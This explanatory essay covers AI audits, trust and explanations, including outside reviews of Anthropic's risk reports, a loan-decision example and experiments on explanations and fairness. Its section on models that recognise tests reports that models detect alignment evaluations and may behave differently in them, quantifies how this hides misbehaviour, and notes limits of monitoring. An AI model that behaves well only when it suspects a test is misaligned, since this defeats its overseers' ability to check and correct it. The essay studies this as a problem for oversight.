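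An audit is worth little if the auditor depends on the company's own account. IEEE describes how courts have often admitted evidence from DNA-matching programs based on journal articles in which only the developers or crime laboratories reported results. The journals' reviewers judged whether those results would interest scientists, without searching the software for faults that might affect a particular defendant. To check Ana's bank properly, an auditor would need to run the network, choose the test cases herself and publish what she finds, even if the bank pays her.

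### Outside scrutiny of frontier models

Checking a credit model is fairly simple, because a loan is either repaid or not. It is much harder to check frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, for rare and catastrophic behaviour. Anthropic assesses this danger in its own risk reports, and in August 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

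Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for the research group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

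An outsider can therefore accept a company's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument. This matters because a safety case that rests on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. A regulator who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss this.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

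METR has since had more access. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and could say when Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust, as Ana would if an auditor had seen the bank's model but could tell her only the verdict.

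More companies will soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here simply means AI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed:

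- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

No date is set for finishing an audit. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Audits of company accounts can work because auditors can check the figures against accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anything similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. She writes that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine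 human control. An auditor could still usefully check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and had its monitoring switched on.

### Models that recognise tests

Validation depends on a system behaving in use as it did in testing, and Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had installed software that switched on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

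Ana's network could do this only if someone rigged it, because it receives only a few numbers about an applicant. A language model receives far more, and it can learn the signs of a test during training without an engineer writing a test detector for it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether it acts as its developer intends. OpenAI has also noticed that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

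A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *m* be the share of real tasks on which a model misbehaves, and *r* the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, and otherwise behaves as it would in use, then

misbehaviour seen in tests = (1 − r) × m

Suppose *m* is 5%. If the model recognises no tests, 100 tests have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one case of misbehaviour. If it recognises 96% of them, the rate of misbehaviour seen in testing falls to 0.2%, and 100 tests have an 82% chance of finding nothing. Running more tests of the same kind improves detection only slowly, and a developer cannot tell from a clean record whether the model is safe or recognises tests.

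Despite the 96% finding, the model may have behaved just as it would have without suspecting a test. It might also suspect a test during much of its real work, in which case its good behaviour could carry over. The important question is whether the model can tell tests from real use and acts differently as a result. The 96% does not settle either point, but a regulator can no longer assume that the answer is no. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

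Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise. If Marta's employer uses a language model to screen applicants, an auditor could resubmit last month's real CVs through the ordinary system, with one detail changed in each. The model would have little evidence that it was being tested. This method does not work for catastrophic behaviour, because no developer can give a model a real chance to sabotage a power grid just to see what it does.

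For those risks, developers have to monitor the model during its real work, but UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Developers can also look inside the model. Anthropic's auditors did this when they weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal pattern for recognising tests and saw the model misbehave more often. To do so, they had to understand the part of the model that made their other test results unreliable, though not the whole model.

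## Whether understanding is what makes people trust AI

Trust is an attitude that people can have for good or bad reasons, while a system is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do. Suppose auditors test the bank's network thoroughly and find it reliable. Ana might still not trust it, or she might have trusted it all along because the bank's letters are clear and polite.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, cites two accidents to show how far people's trust in a machine can differ from its reliability. In 2009, the pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 trusted the autopilot too much and kept relying on it after an altimeter had failed, and the plane crashed. In 2012, the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the navigation computer's route because he trusted it too little, and the ship hit a reef.

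Trust can also be correct by luck. In 2021 the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the bank switched to a much worse network and Ana's trust depended on published test results, it should fall when the next results appeared. Her trust would stay the same if it depended on the polite letters, so it would not have been warranted even when the network was good.

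Whether a system deserves trust also depends on what people trust it to do. The bank's network could deserve the bank's trust by keeping losses low across thousands of loans and still not deserve Ana's, because she needs it to be right about her.

People who call understanding a precondition of trust may mean that nobody will trust a system they cannot understand, a prediction that experiments can test. They may instead mean that nobody should trust such a system, which is a claim about when trust is warranted.

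### Running a system or looking inside it

Shen argues that trust in an opaque system can be warranted. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker, but gradually learn to trust it. Shen sorts people by how much access they have to a system:

| Level | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the system exists | A customer whom a bank's software never shows a cheaper loan |
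| 1 | Knows about it, but can run it only a little or not at all | Ana with her refusal letter |
| 2 | Can run it at will, but cannot see how it works | An auditor testing the bank's neural network |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | An auditor testing Ana's four-number formula |

The argument that level 2 is enough runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is a calculation. It gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, if we count any random numbers it uses as part of the input.
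2. To decide whether to trust it, a person estimates P(the system does what she needs | evidence of how it behaves).
3. Someone who can run the system on any data and any task can collect that evidence.
4. So she can decide whether to trust the system without seeing inside it.

Shen then considers someone who can read a system but not run it. Reading may be enough for a short program, but engineers test long ones even after reading the code carefully. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned users about bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Mathematicians have shown that, for some programs, certain questions about their behaviour can be answered only by running them. Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the system at will is both. The paper's title states this without qualification,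 but the text claims only that "on many real problems" interpretability is insufficient and running the system is necessary.

The argument for level 2 is good in principle, but step 3 has two hidden difficulties. First, an auditor who runs the network on Ana's record a thousand times will get 43% every time, and will learn whether that is a good estimate only from data on who repaid. Second, no one can try every input, and good test results can mislead if the model recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Shen, who wrote before such cases, accepts that testing without looking inside may take "enormous effort".

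The claim that people must run a system to trust it seems too strong. A patient with a pacemaker has never run it at will. She relies on her own experience and on other people's tests, so she needs someone competent to have run it and a reason to believe them. With a points card, reading and running are the same, because anyone who can follow the sum can work it out for any applicant.

Shen still sees a use for interpretability, mainly in finding faults. One image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoon in the picture. Knowing this, someone can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon, without having to collect new photographs. But even dozens of sensible-looking findings about a model would not show that it works. By this reasoning, looking inside a system is more useful for correcting misplaced trust than for establishing that trust is deserved.

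### People who are judged once

People usually come to trust a machine they don't understand by using it repeatedly. A pacemaker patient, for example, can check her pulse every day. Ana has no such chance, because she receives only one decision and, since she never gets the loan, cannot find out whether she would have repaid it.

Shen would have developers prepare evidence for people like Ana, much as lawyers do for a jury. Each item would pair a test result with the conclusion it supports. The conclusion must not go beyond what the result shows. For example, some early medical models did well at the hospital that supplied their training data, and their developers wrongly concluded that they would do well elsewhere. But unlike a jury, Ana would hear from only one side, the bank or its vendor. She would need an independent auditor, or the chance to try some inputs herself.

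Shen also largely sets aside cases in which one person uses AI to decide about another, while saying that these are common and especially hard. Ana has to consider whether the network is reliable, whether the bank has judged its reliability correctly, and whether she trusts the bank. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons, since one country can be sure that another's missiles work and still fear how the other country will use them. Ana could accept that the network is accurate and still doubt that the bank would correct a mix-up in her file. Shen thinks regulation and openness about engineering practices are crucial here. So transparency is still needed even if the argument succeeds in removing the need for interpretability.

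Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, distinguishes between systems by risk. She calls explainability a core component of trust-based regulation, but not a necessary one. Someone who uses AI to design a birthday card doesn't care how it made the picture as long as she likes it, but someone whose credit score is lower than she expected may want to check the data, decide whether she consented to its use, improve her score or prepare a lawsuit.

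Risk explains only part of the difference between these cases. The user of the birthday card can also see whether the result is good. Jonas's insulin pump could kill him, but he can tell from his blood sugar within hours whether a dose was right, so he may need an explanation less than Ana does. Explanations matter most when the stakes are high and the person cannot judge the result otherwise. Several of Langenbucher's uses for explanations also suit people who do not trust the lender. If an explanation shows Ana a missed payment that isn't hers, it is useful to her even though it should lower her trust in the bank.

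### The Dublin court experiment

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

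| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are sizeable changes, especially the 1.4-point rise in confidence. But even with an explanation, average confidence was barely above the middle of the scale, and people still leaned towards appealing. The researchers found that explanations worked by making the process seem fairer. A feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

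None of this shows that the explanations made trust more warranted, because an explanation may reduce appeals by reassuring people without showing that the decision was right. Suppose 100 people lose cases like this, 20 of them wrongly, and an explanation cuts the share who appeal from 60% to 45% in both groups. The number of wrong rulings that nobody appeals then rises from 8 to 11. An explanation that helped people judge their rulings would reduce appeals among the 80 who rightly lost and increase them among the 20 who wrongly lost. To find out whether explanations do this, researchers would have to give people both right and wrong rulings and compare their appeals.

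Courts have little evidence of this kind. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in justice systems, found that evaluations mostly measure efficiency and task performance, and pay too little attention to fairness and to whether people understand what happens to them. This gap matters because the systems may have serious faults. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study that found AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". A litigant could read an accurate account of how such a system works and trust it more, without realising that the other side's lawyer might have swayed its verdict.

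### Reasons with nothing in them

If people trusted explanations only for what they contain, an empty explanation should have no effect. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this with 4,250 people in Germany in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. Each participant read letters about three decisions by public authorities, concerning a refugee's transfer to another centre, a daycare place and a university application. The letters came from either a named official or a fully automated system, and gave one of four kinds of reason or none. In the daycare letter, the empty reason was that the allocation followed "the applicable regulations", and the fullest was that the centres the mother had chosen had no free places.

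Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the treatment from 1 to 7. Compared with a letter that gave no reason, the average of the two ratings rose by:

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reference to regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Why this applicant was refused | 0.82 | 1.22 |

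People responded to the content of the reasons, and individual reasons helped most when a machine had decided. These reasons also narrowed the gap between human and automated decisions from about 0.5 points or more to about 0.2. But a sentence with no information about the case still had a quarter of the effect of the fullest reason when the decision was automated, and almost half when it was human. Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons rather than taking them from a working system, so participants could not have been responding to whether a reason was faithful.

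An experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues suggests that empty reasons persuade people less when more is at stake. When someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if the person gave no reason, and 93% agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies". For 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. Losing a court case matters far more than waiting for 20 pages, so real litigants may be harder to reassure than people who imagine a case for a survey.

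*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether AI-written explanations help people judge a model's predictions. Participants saw a prediction with SHAP values and other figures, then judged how large the model's error was. Some also read an explanation that a language model had written for that prediction, while others read one written for a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the matching one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, differences that could be due to chance. Both kinds of explanation increased confidence, though the evidence for the mismatched one was borderline. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the matching explanation, but there was no sign that people noticed when an explanation belonged to another prediction.

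*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also found that such systems can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. A court or bank therefore cannot judge an explanation's quality by how persuasive it is.

### Spotting a wrong decision

Other experiments ask whether explanations help people tell good decisions from bad ones. The largest about loans is Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator. They recruited 8,860 UK adults, who each judged five invented credit decisions and earned money for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used false data, others because its rule was flawed. Each participant saw one of four explanations:

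- all the data available to the algorithm
- the features that mattered to its decisions
- parts of both
- parts of both, plus the exact rule it had applied

On average, people judged the algorithm's decisions best when the explanation showed them only the available data. This explanation helped them challenge a flawed rule, such as one that ignored relevant information about the applicant, but made them worse at noticing false data. People who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident that they could judge its decisions, but on average judged them worse.

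Belton and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. More information may make an error harder to spot, or people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. Ana could likewise confirm that the total on the bank's points card is −3 without asking whether the card's rules make sense. The experiment does not show that she would be better off with no explanation, because every group received one. Participants were also judging invented people, whereas Ana knows which payments she missed.

 

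In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model calculated its estimates were better at predicting them, but worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to take in. That year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

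Explanations can work better when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system that sometimes gave the wrong exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's mistakes easy to see, people followed wrong advice less often. Ana's letter could work the same way if it names the two missed payments and their dates, because she can check those against her bank statements but can't check a SHAP value of −1.5.

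Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. Explanations thus tend to raise trust somewhat, but there is little sign that they generally improve decisions.

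### What else trust depends on

Understanding is one influence on trust among several, and often not the largest, so the prediction that people will not trust what they cannot understand is too strong. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer varied how much an AI system revealed about how it allocated resources, and whether the outcome favoured the participant. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust, perceived fairness and acceptance. Courts and lenders cannot rely on favourable outcomes to earn trust, because they have to decide against some people.

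Beliefs about accuracy matter too. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. A hearing and a more interpretable decision both narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances closed it. The gap came more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether it let people speak. Good test results might therefore also reassure the public, and that reassurance would be warranted if the tests were sound.

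People nevertheless say they want explanations. For *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) surveyed bank employees and the general public. They report that respondents wanted a right to know why a bank refused them credit, including the criteria and their weights. They argue for such a right in UK law, partly because customers may distrust both banks and algorithms. The surveys are good evidence that people want explanations, but the loan experiment suggests that people may welcome details that do not help them spot a mistake.

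People subject to AI decisions may also need information other than weights. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need to know what a system is for and how an organisation uses it, as well as how it processes their data. Ana could use that information to object to the bank's cut-off, which a list of her three inputs would not justify.

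Explanations can be justified on grounds other than trust. In D-ITP's *AI in court* (2026), the researcher Ljubiša Metikoš says that citizens need explanations to contest decisions, and that leaving a system a black box shows "a profound lack of respect". The Dublin results suggest that many people would agree that this is disrespectful. If a court owes litigants an explanation for these reasons, it owes one even when the explanation makes them trust the court less and appeal more.
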